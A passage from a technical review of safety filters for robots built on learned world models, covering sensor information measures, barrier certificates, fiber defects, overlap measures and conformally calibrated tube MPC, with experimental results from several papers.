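In the wax task, a classifier using colour images reached 87% accuracy but supplied only 0.22 of the available information. With infrared images, accuracy was 97% and the share was 0.80. Some of this advantage arose because the labels came from the infrared camera.

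The estimate is a lower bound because it replaces H(Y | X) with the prediction error of a simple linear classifier trained on the frozen image encoder's output. A low score can therefore mean that the camera missed the information, the encoder dropped it, or the classifier failed to extract it. The wax scores also came from only four test trajectories.

### Measuring a prediction gap

The rollout diagnostic tests predictions instead of single images. It gives the world model five frames from a held-out recording and then only the recorded actions. The model predicts 16 steps ahead, which is about five seconds in the wax task. The team then checks whether the failure classifier labels the predicted states correctly.

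| World model for the wax task | Share of safety information in the images | Wrong labels in 16-step predictions | Pan lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.22 | 17% | 3 of 20 |
| Colour and infrared | 0.85 | 2% | 20 of 20 |
| Colour, with infrared during training only | 0.15 | 10% | 20 of 20 |

Summary scores can mislead here too. About 90% of the frames were safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would have an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall). Kim and colleagues report 0.90 for the colour-only model and call its predictions relatively accurate.

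The colour-only model and the model with infrared input each missed about a fifth of the unsafe frames, but the colour-only model also labelled 16% of safe frames as unsafe, compared with less than 1% for the other. A false alarm about lifting the pan is dangerous, even though false alarms usually seem less so than missed hazards, because it removes the only way to prevent overheating.

Both diagnostics are empirical. Mootz and colleagues point out that the information measure ignores how the missing variable changes over time, though this change is central to their theorem on which missing variables are fatal.

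### Extra sensors during training only

The third model in the table receives only colour images, but during training its decoder also has to reconstruct the infrared images. The robot therefore needs no infrared camera in use. Training the decoder this way raised the number of successful lifts from 3 in 20 to 20 in 20.

The encoder's share of safety information remained low, at 0.15, because training cannot add temperature information to a colour image. The improvement probably comes from the model's memory and its better predictions. A sequence of colour images shows how long the pan has been near the plate, and by reconstructing the infrared images the model learns that wax warms near the plate and cools when the arm lifts the pan. The filter can then choose the right action without the exact temperature.

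The filter without infrared input still cannot time its interventions precisely. The filter with infrared input intervened just before the limit, while this one intervened at widely varying temperatures and often much earlier. Its implicit temperature estimate also depends on conditions being similar to those in training. If the plate were hotter than usual, the model could underestimate the temperature, and the colour images might not reveal the error.

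The result also shows a limit to what the mutual-information score can predict. On single images, this model scores slightly worse than the colour-only one, yet its filter worked in every trial. The score helps to identify an inadequate sensor, but testing a filter also requires checking what the model predicts for the actions that could prevent failure.

Other researchers had already trained robots using sensors that the robots would not have at deployment. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) used cameras to train robots to run over hurdles, then ran them without cameras. Across their tasks, the resulting policies often performed about as well as policies that kept the extra sensors. *PIGDreamer* (2025) applies the idea to safe reinforcement learning. It trains a second world model on the true state, uses that model to improve the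 first model and the critics, and leaves it out at deployment. *JEPA-x* (2026) adds that a model for several tasks needs extra information whose meaning stays the same across different objects and interactions.

### Calibration and its cost

In the rice task, all 50 runs with a filled bottle ended in a spill before calibration. Kim and colleagues then used recorded spills to calibrate the controller's threshold so that, under exchangeability, the controller would accept a spill-causing action sequence with probability at most 12%. With the colour-only model, the controller had to refuse any sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, whereas with the model that included touch, it could use a threshold of 24%.

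Calibration reduced spills from filled bottles to 14%, but the colour-only controller then allowed only 18% of pours from empty bottles, compared with 60% for the controller with touch. Calibration prevented spills by blocking most pours, and the colour-only controller still had little ability to tell a full bottle from an empty one. If its score had been unrelated to the bottle's contents, a 12% threshold would have allowed about 12% of pours from empty bottles, not far from the measured 18%.

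The 12% bound also applies to a single action sequence, and a whole run may offer several chances to accept a bad one.

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues shows that the number of safe actions a calibrated filter blocks depends on the encoder. At the same 2% level, the filter on the world model's latent state blocked 30% of safe actions, while the filter with a separate safety encoder blocked 16%. When a planner steered the ball, the ball reached 39% of reachable goals with the first filter and 72% with the second.

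### Preparing for more than one outcome

A world model can sometimes represent a hidden cause through the spread of its predictions. If the same action has led to different outcomes in the training data, the model can assign some probability to each. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses this spread to choose actions that remain safe under the worst plausible outcome.

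A robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without knowing how slippery the spatula is. The method uses an adversary that changes the world model's predictions to make failure more likely. Penalties keep the altered predictions close to the original ones and discourage latent states unlike the training data. In experiments with the real robot, the method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

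The restriction to familiar latent states is essential. In a simulated task where a robot slides one block onto another, the full method succeeded in 73% of runs with one task policy. Without the restriction, no runs succeeded, because the adversary could make every action appear to fail. The method also helped when the team held the simulation's physical properties constant, since images can still leave small differences in position or angle unclear. But Seo and Bajcsy note that the method cannot recover outcomes the world model never learned to represent.

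### Whether more data would have helped

The first of the four premises, that the state holds everything relevant to safety, failed in both tasks. The labels did not cause the failures, because the infrared camera measured the wax directly and a spill is visible. The dynamics were wrong partly because a model that does not represent temperature or the bottle's contents cannot reliably predict what depends on them.

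More colour images would probably not have solved the rice problem, just as more data cannot separate two carts that share a latent state. If half the bottles are full and look the same as the empty ones, even the best model would predict a 50% chance of a spill for every bottle, and the controller would have to either allow every pour or refuse them all. The controller needs a different kind of information, such as touch, to tell the bottles apart.

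The answer is less clear for the wax. The model trained with infrared images shows that colour video contained enough information to choose the right action. The colour-only model also learned from labels based on temperature, but these recorded only whether the wax was above the limit, while infrared images show how warm it is. More labelled colour video might therefore have taught the model to lift the pan, although a single colour image would still not show the exact temperature.

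More data may also fail to help when the camera captures a hazard but the encoder discards it, because the training objective itself may allow the encoder to do so, as in the proof by Toso and colleagues. A different objective or a second encoder can help, but how much depends on which is used. In the maze, the filter using the separate safety encoder distinguished most of the paired scenes, but adding safety labels to the world model's own training raised the share distinguished only from zero to 10%.

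## Barrier certificates: when a proof about the latent state holds for the real system

The wax and rice experiments show that a filter can fail when its latent state omits something relevant to safety, but not how much an encoder can safely omit. Theorems about barrier functions establish this, at least for simple systems. Some omissions require a fixed safety margin, while others rule out any guarantee.

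### The classical guarantee

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the number is negative for every failure state. In each state, at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. At h = 0 it may not fall at all.

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The classical guarantee is that the set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if the controller always picks an action that satisfies the inequality. This set contains no failure states, so a system that starts in it never fails.

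Suppose a controller sets a cart's speed directly, and h is the distance to the wall in metres. Driving towards the wall at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the cart may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away and up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away, and it never touches the wall.

This h does not work for a cart with limited brakes, which cannot slow from 3 m/s to 2 m/s at once when it is 1 m from the wall. The reachability value d − v²/(2a) works because full braking holds it constant. A barrier therefore has to account for what the machine can do, which makes barriers hard to find.

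A barrier filter changes the proposed action only as much as the inequality requires. It slows the cart gradually, whereas a switching filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over.

### The cost of an inaccurate latent model

Constructing a barrier function is NP-hard in general, and the available tools become too slow as the number of variables grows. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore ask when engineers can construct the barrier on a smaller latent state and still rely on it for the real system.

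In this setup, an encoder E turns the state x into a latent state z, and the controller reads only z. A latent barrier φ(z) satisfies the barrier inequality under the latent model. The theorem also requires the model error γ and the slope L. The model error is the largest difference between the true rate of change of z and the rate the model predicts, over all states in the region considered. The slope is the most that φ can change per unit of change in z.

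An error of γ in the motion of z can alter the rate of change of φ by at most Lγ. On the real system, therefore,

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −Lγ/α, so φ cannot fall below that level. When φ is negative, the barrier inequality requires φ to rise under the latent model. At −Lγ/α, the required rise is just fast enough to cancel the largest possible model error. Model error therefore weakens the guarantee from φ ≥ 0 to φ ≥ −Lγ/α.

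This result concerns φ, which depends only on the latent state. To connect the result to physical safety, Lutkus and colleagues define the induced safe set as the latent states to which the encoder maps no unsafe state. If every latent state with φ ≥ −Lγ/α belongs to this set, the real system stays safe.

If a state counts as unsafe when the cart can no longer stop in time, the encoder that keeps only position has a non-empty induced safe set only if the cart has a top speed. Without a top speed, that set is empty and the theorem guarantees nothing, however accurate the latent model is.

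Lutkus and colleagues apply the theorem to a car that must keep its distance from another. The full state has six numbers, and their hand-chosen encoder keeps three: the relative position in two dimensions and the heading of the controlled car. A disturbance that the model leaves out can push the car with strength up to 1, so γ = 1. The barrier has slope 1 and rate 2, which gives a margin of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so they design the barrier for a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the controlled car reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5.

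Their other example does use a learned encoder, which compresses the four-number state of a cart balancing a pole to two numbers. It concerns stability, meaning whether the system settles near its resting point, and the stability theorem has a similar margin. They estimated a model error of only 0.0183, but because the slope is steep (25.6) and the decay is slow (0.15), the margin is 25.6 × 0.0183/0.15 ≈ 3.1. That is almost half the size of the region in which the theorem applies (6.7 in the same units). They checked the conditions on a grid of points, which they say does not rigorously verify the system, and they leave control from camera images to future work.

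### A failure that no monitor can detect

A certificate can be invalid even when the latent model is perfect. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a system with zero model error in which every latent signal indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe.

Here is their construction with illustrative numbers. A system has two variables, and the encoder keeps z and drops y. The controller does nothing, so z stays at 0. The hidden variable starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.5 per second, in proportion to its size:

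y(t) = 0.1 e^(0.5t).

The true safety margin is h = 1 − y. It reaches zero when e^(0.5t) = 10, at t = ln(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6 seconds, and falls to about −13.8 after 10 seconds. Meanwhile z stays at 0, so the latent barrier φ = 1 − z stays at 1. The latent model predicts that z changes only when the controller acts, which is exactly right, so γ = 0.

If the same system starts with y = 0, the hidden variable stays at 0 and the system is safe forever. Both runs produce the same latent states and actions at every moment, so anything a monitor computes from them is also the same. A monitor that raises an alarm in the failing run therefore also raises it in the safe one. This is true even if the monitor has a longer memory or uses ensemble disagreement and prediction errors, as some reachability filters do. The temperature of the wax on the hot plate resembled this hidden variable, since it kept rising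 while the colour image barely changed.

Choosing a different latent barrier doesn't help either. To certify safety, φ(z) must not exceed the true safety value h of any reachable state with latent state z. In the example, h decreases without bound, so no value of φ(0) meets this condition. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which requires a non-empty induced safe set, because the set here is empty.

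The example works only because the hidden variable y never affects z, y grows, and safety falls without limit as y grows. If z instead drifts at a rate of 0.01y, an observer can recover y by dividing the unexplained drift by 0.01, although this also multiplies any measurement error by 100. If y decays instead of growing, it stays within limits that a margin can cover. If safety is 1 − z − 0.5 tanh(y), y can reduce safety by at most 0.5, because tanh never exceeds 1. Then 0.5 − z is a valid certificate even though y grows forever.

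### The fiber defect

Mootz and colleagues measure how much safety can be lost within a fiber when that loss is finite. They pick one reachable reference state on each fiber and define the fiber defect D as the largest amount by which the true safety of another reachable state on that fiber can fall below the reference state's. To get one number for the whole system, they take the largest defect over all reachable fibers.

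Their theorem adds a condition to the ones for model error, namely that φ must not exceed true safety at the reference states. If the system starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The proof has three steps. First, the argument about model error shows that φ stays at or above −Lγ/α. Second, true safety at the reference state is at least φ. Third, true safety at the actual state is at most D lower than at the reference state.

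With L = 1, γ = 0.1, α = 2 and D = 0.4, the true safety value never falls below −(0.05 + 0.4) = −0.45. This lower bound is negative, so failure is still possible. To rule it out, the designer subtracts 0.45 from the barrier and makes the filter enforce the lowered barrier. The original φ then stays at or above 0.4, and the true safety value stays at or above zero. The designer also has to check that the lowered barrier satisfies the inequality, because the machine may not have a suitable action at the new boundary.

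Mootz and colleagues illustrate the defect with a hidden variable y that decays at rate a while a constant push of 0.5 drives it up. The initial value of y is between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent state z stays at 0.5, the latent model is exact, and true safety is 1 − z − 0.5y. Using y = 0 as the reference in their formula gives the latent barrier 1 − z, which equals 0.5 in every row of the table.

| Decay rate a | Upper limit of the hidden variable | Fiber defect | Floor on true safety |
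|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

Calculating the defect exactly requires knowing which states the system can reach. Mootz and colleagues prove a simpler bound that uses only the starting range, the strength of the push, the decay rate and the slope of h along the fiber. For the first row, this bound is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) ≈ 1.4, although the true defect is 0.4. The barrier there is 0.5, which is above the true defect but below the bound, so a designer who relied on the bound could not prove the guarantee even though it holds.

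### Detectability in linear systems

In a linear system, an engineer can work out in advance whether a certificate is possible. Some parts of the state never influence the latent state, even indirectly or after a delay. Mootz and colleagues split this hidden part into modes that decay and modes that grow, and call the safety function safety-detectable if it does not depend on any of the growing modes.

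If the safety function passes this test, every barrier that meets the theorem's conditions transfers to the real system with a finite margin, but if it fails, no continuous barrier does. The result assumes that true safety is a linear function of the state plus a constant, that the visible part of the state stays bounded, and that no hidden mode lies exactly between decay and growth. It also places conditions on the starting states. The test requires one matrix decomposition and one orthogonality check, and engineers can run it before they train a policy or a barrier.

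The controller cannot make a failed test pass, because two states that differ only in their hidden part always receive the same actions. The difference between them therefore evolves as it would without a controller.

Stabilising a system requires more of the encoder than certifying its safety. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller reading only the latent state can stabilise a linear system if and only if every hidden mode decays, which is the standard definition of detectability. A safety certificate can still hold when a hidden mode grows, if safety does not depend on that mode. Prediction training can minimise its loss without preserving any unstable mode, so a low training loss is not evidence that either condition holds.

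Their remedy is the action-recovery loss that the maze's world model also uses. For linear systems, they prove that if the training actions are varied enough, recovering a sequence of actions exactly requires the encoder to keep every direction the actions can reach within that sequence. Exact recovery is possible only if the latent state has at least as many numbers as the whole action sequence, and in practice they only make the error small.

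They tested this on a simulated cart and pole with nonlinear dynamics, using images and measurements of the machine's motion. A controller based on a linear approximation of the latent model balanced the pole in none of ten trials after standard training, and in all ten after training with action recovery. However, planners that optimised whole action sequences in the standard models succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. The standard encoders must therefore have kept enough information to balance the pole, and the linear controller failed because the latent model was inaccurate near the upright position. This is a milder problem than the complete loss of the unstable modes described in the proof.

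### Sixty encoders for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues tested the fiber defect on a similar machine, whose cart must stay within 2 m of the centre of a track. True safety is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at either end. They first used a hand-picked encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. Two runs started with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. The two runs' latent states and model errors were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0 seconds.

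They then trained 60 encoders that compress the four-number state to two numbers. For half of them, they added a safety readout, a training loss that is lower when a linear function can recover the cart's position from the latent state. Controllers built on either kind of encoder imitated an expert equally well.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders with a safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-model error γ, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
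| Margin for model error, average | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders whose estimated bound leaves part of the track usable | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The barrier cannot exceed about 1. For a typical plain encoder, the two margins total 1.0, which uses the entire range. With a safety readout they total about 0.38, which leaves roughly 1.2 m on each side of the centre before correcting for errors in the readout. The encoders with a safety readout had, if anything, slightly higher model error, so choosing encoders by model error would not have found them.

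The rate α also matters, because a higher α shrinks the margin needed to cover model error. At α = 1, the bound was useful for 3 of the 30 encoders with a safety readout, and at α = 8 it was useful for all 30. It was not useful for any of the plain encoders at any value of α.

Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track, so the split does not mean that the plain encoders behaved unsafely. The table leaves out the exception, a plain encoder. In one of its runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier was still at 0.26. Mootz and colleagues estimated all these quantities from sampled runs and do not claim to certify any encoder. Their encoders also received the true state rather than images, so nobody has yet shown that the estimates work for a world model trained on camera data.

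### Checking every state the sensors allow

Sensor error is a separate problem because a filter may calculate a positive barrier value for the estimated state when the slightly different true state has a negative one. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by checking every state consistent with the measurement.

They represent the possible states as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. They pass this shape through the encoder, enclosing the result at each layer so that no possible latent state is left out. When the barrier is a linear function, its lowest value over the shape is its value at the centre minus the most that each direction can lower it. If the barrier is 0.05 at the centre and three directions can lower it by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, its lowest value is −0.01, a violation that a filter checking only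 the centre would miss.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to carry a load on a rigid rod through a gate 1.2 m wide. The encoder compressed 16 state variables to eight, and three barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. The quadrotor and load got through in all five test scenarios when the filter checked the whole set, but in only one when it checked just the centre. Adding a fixed margin of 0.031 to every barrier in the centre check raised the number to two. The uncertainty lowered the vertical barrier by 0.070 on average and the energy barrier by 0.006, so the fixed margin was too small for the vertical barrier and larger than necessary for the energy barrier.

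Wu and colleagues prove that their calculation covers every latent state the measurement allows, but they do not obtain a guarantee for the physical quadrotor. The largest error of the latent model near the gate was 2.46, and when they include it in the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, all three barriers have negative margins, from −0.67 to −2.33. The barriers are also linear functions fitted to training data, so a positive value does not prove that the load will clear the gate.

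Checking a set of states does not remove the fiber defect either. Mootz and colleagues point out that better sensors shrink the set of states consistent with a measurement but do not change which states the encoder merges.

### Networks trained to resemble a barrier

The theorems above assume that φ satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere in the region considered. Many learned barriers come without a proof of this. They are networks trained with penalties for violating the inequality on sampled data, and low penalties on those samples do not show that the inequality holds elsewhere.

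*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) trains a barrier for a robot arm that plans its movements in a learned latent space. The training penalises the network if its output is too low on safe states, too high on unsafe ones, or falls too quickly between consecutive states. During planning, a correction moves each step closer to satisfying the inequality. A separate geometric simulator then checks every plan for collisions.

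With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans made with the barrier reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 settings of a collision classifier. With four possible obstacle positions, 83.8% did. These are useful improvements for a planner, but the network is not acting as a true barrier. At the best setting for the fixed obstacle, 18% of plans collided, and 11.8% did even when the rule allowed no decrease in the barrier. The correction relies on a linear approximation, and a step that looks safe in the latent space can decode into an unsafe movement of the arm.

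With random obstacles, success dropped to 33.0%. Ravula and Ramesh had trained the barrier on movements from a planner that ignored obstacles, and they attribute the drop partly to the corrected planner visiting different states. The average barrier value before correction was −0.28, which is outside the barrier's intended safe set. From there, the rule at the best-performing setting only requires the next value to rise to about −0.27.

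Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, start from the latent reachability filter that stopped a robot from spilling an open bag of sweets. An exact reachability value can serve as a barrier because it satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is non-negative. The learned value function is less suitable in practice. It inherits abrupt jumps near failure from the underlying classifier and gives the filter little basis for comparing actions before then.

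They prove an upper bound on the slope of the value function that is proportional to the slope of the classifier's output. This bound limits how sharply the value function can change, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem assumes that nearby states separate slowly, by less than about 1% per step if the discount factor is 0.99, which excludes many unstable systems. To make the classifier smoother, they add a penalty on its gradient. They also train the value function on actions from the task policy as well as the safety policy, because the filter will have to evaluate the task policy's actions.

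The resulting filter, LatentCBF, looks for an action that lets the value fall by no more than a fixed share and is as close as possible to the task policy's choice. The team ran 60 trials with each filter on a real robot arm. With no filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of trials. The switching filter and LatentCBF both prevented every spill, but the arm lifted the bag successfully in 38% of trials with the switching filter and 80% with LatentCBF. No spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Nakamura and colleagues state that they cannot give formal guarantees because they rely on learned latent states, learned dynamics and approximate reinforcement learning.

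### How many safe actions an encoder forces a filter to refuse

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical safety function, but many datasets contain only images, actions and labels recording whether each action turned out to be safe. If the label serves as the safety function, the defect equals 1 whenever a fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe case, so it cannot distinguish a slightly flawed encoder from a useless one.

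In their maze study, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues propose a measure for such data called overlap. They group similar latent states and similar actions into cells, because two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

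Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells. Cell A holds 60 of them and no hazards, cell B holds 30 and five hazards, and cell C holds 10 and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C, including their 40 safe actions, to avoid every recorded hazard. Refusing only those two cells is enough, so the lowest possible refusal rate for safe actions is 40%, which is also the overlap. The general proof uses the same count for any number of cells.

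The maze experiment divided the latent states into 100 groups and the actions into nine, and compared three ways of using the safety labels. Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
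| The world model itself, along with its usual training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder was clearly the best of the three. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of episodes ending in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. Adding the labels to the world model's training barely changed the overlap.

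A filter can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap, because the trained classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. This is how the filter on the unchanged world model could refuse only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, it fell to 37% for the separate encoder and about 85% for the unchanged world model. If every cell held a single recorded action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so overlaps are comparable only at the same resolution.

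Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use its input. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the full true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. The full state contains everything relevant to safety, but the separate encoder had already learned to arrange that information for the filter's decision.

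## Safe planning with error bounds calibrated on data

A planner chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance, so it can rule out unsafe sequences during the search, whereas a safety filter corrects actions that another policy proposes. When the state space is known, a symbolic planner guarantees that the machine can carry out every step of the plan, and robust model predictive control (robust MPC) guarantees that the machine avoids the failure set under every disturbance within a known bound. Researchers have adapted both to learned states.

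### Which symbols a planner needs

A symbolic planner works with statements that are true or false, such as "the cupboard door is open", and with skills, such as "pick up the bottle". Each skill is described by its preconditions and effects. If these descriptions are correct, the machine can execute any plan the planner finds.

Usually a person writes the descriptions. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out which symbols a robot would need to learn for itself. They treat a symbol as the name of a set of low-level states. For each skill, the robot must be able to represent the initiation set, the states from which it can carry out the skill. It must also be able to compute the image, the set of states it might end up in, given the states it might start from.

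Suppose a robot plans to open a cupboard and then pick up a bottle, and it may start anywhere in a set Z. The plan is certain to be executable if and only if Z lies entirely inside the initiation set of "open" and the image of Z under "open" lies entirely inside the initiation set of "pick up". If the door sometimes sticks halfway and blocks the arm, the image includes a state from which "pick up" fails, so the plan is not certain to be executable. Konidaris and colleagues prove that initiation sets and images are sufficient to judge plans of any length. They are also necessary, because the test is exact.

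Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, but they are simple for skills that drive certain variables to a target and leave the rest unchanged. In a simulated playroom with 33 continuous features and 20 skills, an ordinary planner using such symbols found a solution in a few milliseconds. The team also built a robot that learned its symbols from point clouds, map positions and joint angles.

The theorem assumes exact sets, but classifiers that a robot learns from data are wrong about some states. A second version of the theory replaces sets with probability distributions and calculates a plan's chance of success, which is correct if the learned distributions are correct. Both versions address only whether the robot can execute the plan. The arm may still knock over a glass on its way to the bottle unless someone also makes each skill safe.

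Later researchers tested the approach on skills that a robot had learned itself. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) examines how the quality of the resulting symbols relates to how well the procedure generalises from low-level data. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies a further limitation: the agent has to relearn its symbols for every new task.

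In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) use GPT-5 to help learn symbols from camera images. When their model predicts that two attempts at a skill will both succeed but one fails, they prompt GPT-5 for a new statement that distinguishes the two situations. They prove that a model is sound and complete if it is exactly right about where each skill succeeds and what success looks like (soundness here excludes plans with ambiguous effects). For the learned model, they prove only that it agrees with every transition observed so far.

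Another of their theorems shows that the average error shrinks as the robot collects more episodes, provided GPT-5 labels every image correctly. With a million candidate models, the bound requires about 1,700 episodes to show with 95% confidence that this error is at most 1%.

Yang and colleagues also tested soundness with impossible tasks, for which a sound model should find no plan. In a simulated kitchen, their method rejected all of them and solved 74% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. A version that explored at random also rejected every impossible task but solved only 4% of easy ones, so rejecting impossible tasks is not enough by itself. On a real robot arm, the method rejected only 67% of impossible tasks. Rules written by an expert rejected only 47%, so some of the errors may have come from misread images.

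### Tubes, tightened constraints and recursive feasibility

In model predictive control (MPC), a planner chooses actions for a short horizon, carries out the first one, observes the new state and plans again. Robust MPC also accounts for disturbances. It plans a nominal trajectory, which the system would follow without disturbances, and surrounds it with a tube that contains every state the disturbances could cause.

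Suppose a cart moves by the commanded distance at each step, plus or minus up to 2 cm. If it follows a fixed list of commands, the errors can add up to 20 cm after 10 steps. If it corrects half of its deviation from the nominal trajectory at each step, the deviation is at most 2 cm after one step, 3 cm after two and 3.5 cm after three, and it never exceeds 4 cm. The planner can therefore keep the tube clear of a wall by keeping the nominal trajectory at least 4 cm away. Adding this margin is called constraint tightening.

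The planner also needs recursive feasibility, which means that if a plan satisfying the constraints exists now, one will exist at every later step. The earlier cart needs 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s. If it is moving at that speed only 2 m from the wall, a planner that looks half a second ahead can still find a plan that satisfies the constraints, because the cart will travel at most 1.5 m in that time if it does not accelerate. But the cart can no longer stop before the wall, so the planner will soon have no safe plan left.

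The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe forever. At the next step, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one action from that controller. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for linear systems this way.

System level synthesis is a method for choosing the corrections together with the plan. When the cart corrects half of its deviation at each step, a push of 1 cm leaves a deviation of 1 cm, then 0.5 cm, then 0.25 cm. System level synthesis treats such responses as unknowns to optimise. They have to satisfy

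Φˣ(k+1, j) = A(k) Φˣ(k, j) + B(k) Φᵘ(k, j),

where Φˣ(k, j) is the effect of a disturbance at step j on the state at step k, and Φᵘ(k, j) is its effect on the action. A(k) and B(k) describe how small changes in the state and action affect the next state. The sum of the responses gives the width of the tube. For linear systems, this turns the search for good corrections into a convex problem, which solvers handle efficiently. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, run the calculation on a graphics processor. Their solver takes 20 milliseconds on average for models of legged robots with up to 75 state variables.

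### A tube around a latent trajectory

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies system level synthesis to a world model learned from images. The planner has no access to the physical state, the true dynamics, or any specification of which variables matter.

The world model follows the design of LeWorldModel but has a much smaller latent state. In the three tasks with safety constraints, the encoder reduces an image to 5 or 12 numbers. The method then appends the change in each number since the previous image, so the latent state has 10 or 24 numbers and includes some information about speed. The predictor trains on its own predictions over five steps, so it learns to limit the growth of its errors. In a task where a two-joint arm has to reach a target, the planner succeeded in 83.5% of runs with this model and 24.5% with a model trained to predict only one step ahead.

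A robust planner also needs a bound on the model's error. Nath and colleagues first estimate the shape of typical errors with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how large errors tend to be in each direction. For each calibration transition, they calculate the prediction error e and the score

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e.

This score measures the error relative to the typical error in each direction. If typical errors are 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an error of 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second has a score of (0.3/0.2)² + (0.1/0.1)² = 3.25. Conformal calibration sets a threshold q, and all errors with scores up to q form an ellipsoid. With q = 9, the ellipsoid extends 0.6 in the first direction and 0.3 in the second.

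The calibration divides a failure budget δ equally among the steps of a plan, so a budget of 10% over 20 steps leaves 0.5% per step. The threshold is then the kth smallest of n calibration scores, where k is (n + 1) × 0.995, rounded up. With fewer than 199 calibration transitions, k exceeds n, so the threshold is infinite and the planner has no usable bound.

The failure set must also be defined in the latent space. For each task, the team rendered images of permitted and forbidden configurations in a simulator and trained a classifier that scores safer latent states higher. They then used held-out images of forbidden configurations to raise the score a state needs to count as safe, so that the classifier wrongly accepts at most a chosen fraction of them.

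A further constraint keeps the planner close to the latent states in the calibration data. The team fits another ellipsoid to these states, sized to contain about 90% of them, and the whole tube has to stay inside it.

The planner inserts the error ellipsoid at each step, uses system level synthesis to calculate how the errors spread, and tightens the safety constraint by the resulting margin. If the classifier requires a score of 0.2 and errors could lower the score by 0.3, the nominal trajectory has to score at least 0.5.

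### What the theorem covers

Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state and the actions stay inside the tube for all T steps of a plan with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the error at each step is exchangeable with the calibration errors, that the ellipsoids used in planning contain the ellipsoids at the states the system actually reaches, and that the controller handles every disturbance inside them.

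In the proof, the error at each step lies outside its ellipsoid with probability at most δ/T, so the probability that this happens in at least one of the T steps is at most δ. If no error leaves its ellipsoid, the controller keeps the system inside the tube.

The method replaces the worst-case disturbance bound with a quantile of recorded errors. A classical tube contains the system under every permitted disturbance, and with recursive feasibility it does so for as long as the system runs. The new guarantee covers only one plan, and the planner makes a new plan after every action, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe over the whole run falls with each new plan. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) states this explicitly for an earlier version of the method that used hand-specified states.

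The table applies the same addition to the settings in *Pixels to Proofs*, treating the stated calibration level as the total allowed for one plan. The last column converts steps to seconds using the training data's recording rate.

| Task | Budget per plan | Steps per plan | Budget per step | Fewest calibration transitions | Budgets add up to 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 10% | 5 | 2% | 49 | 50 steps, or 1 second |
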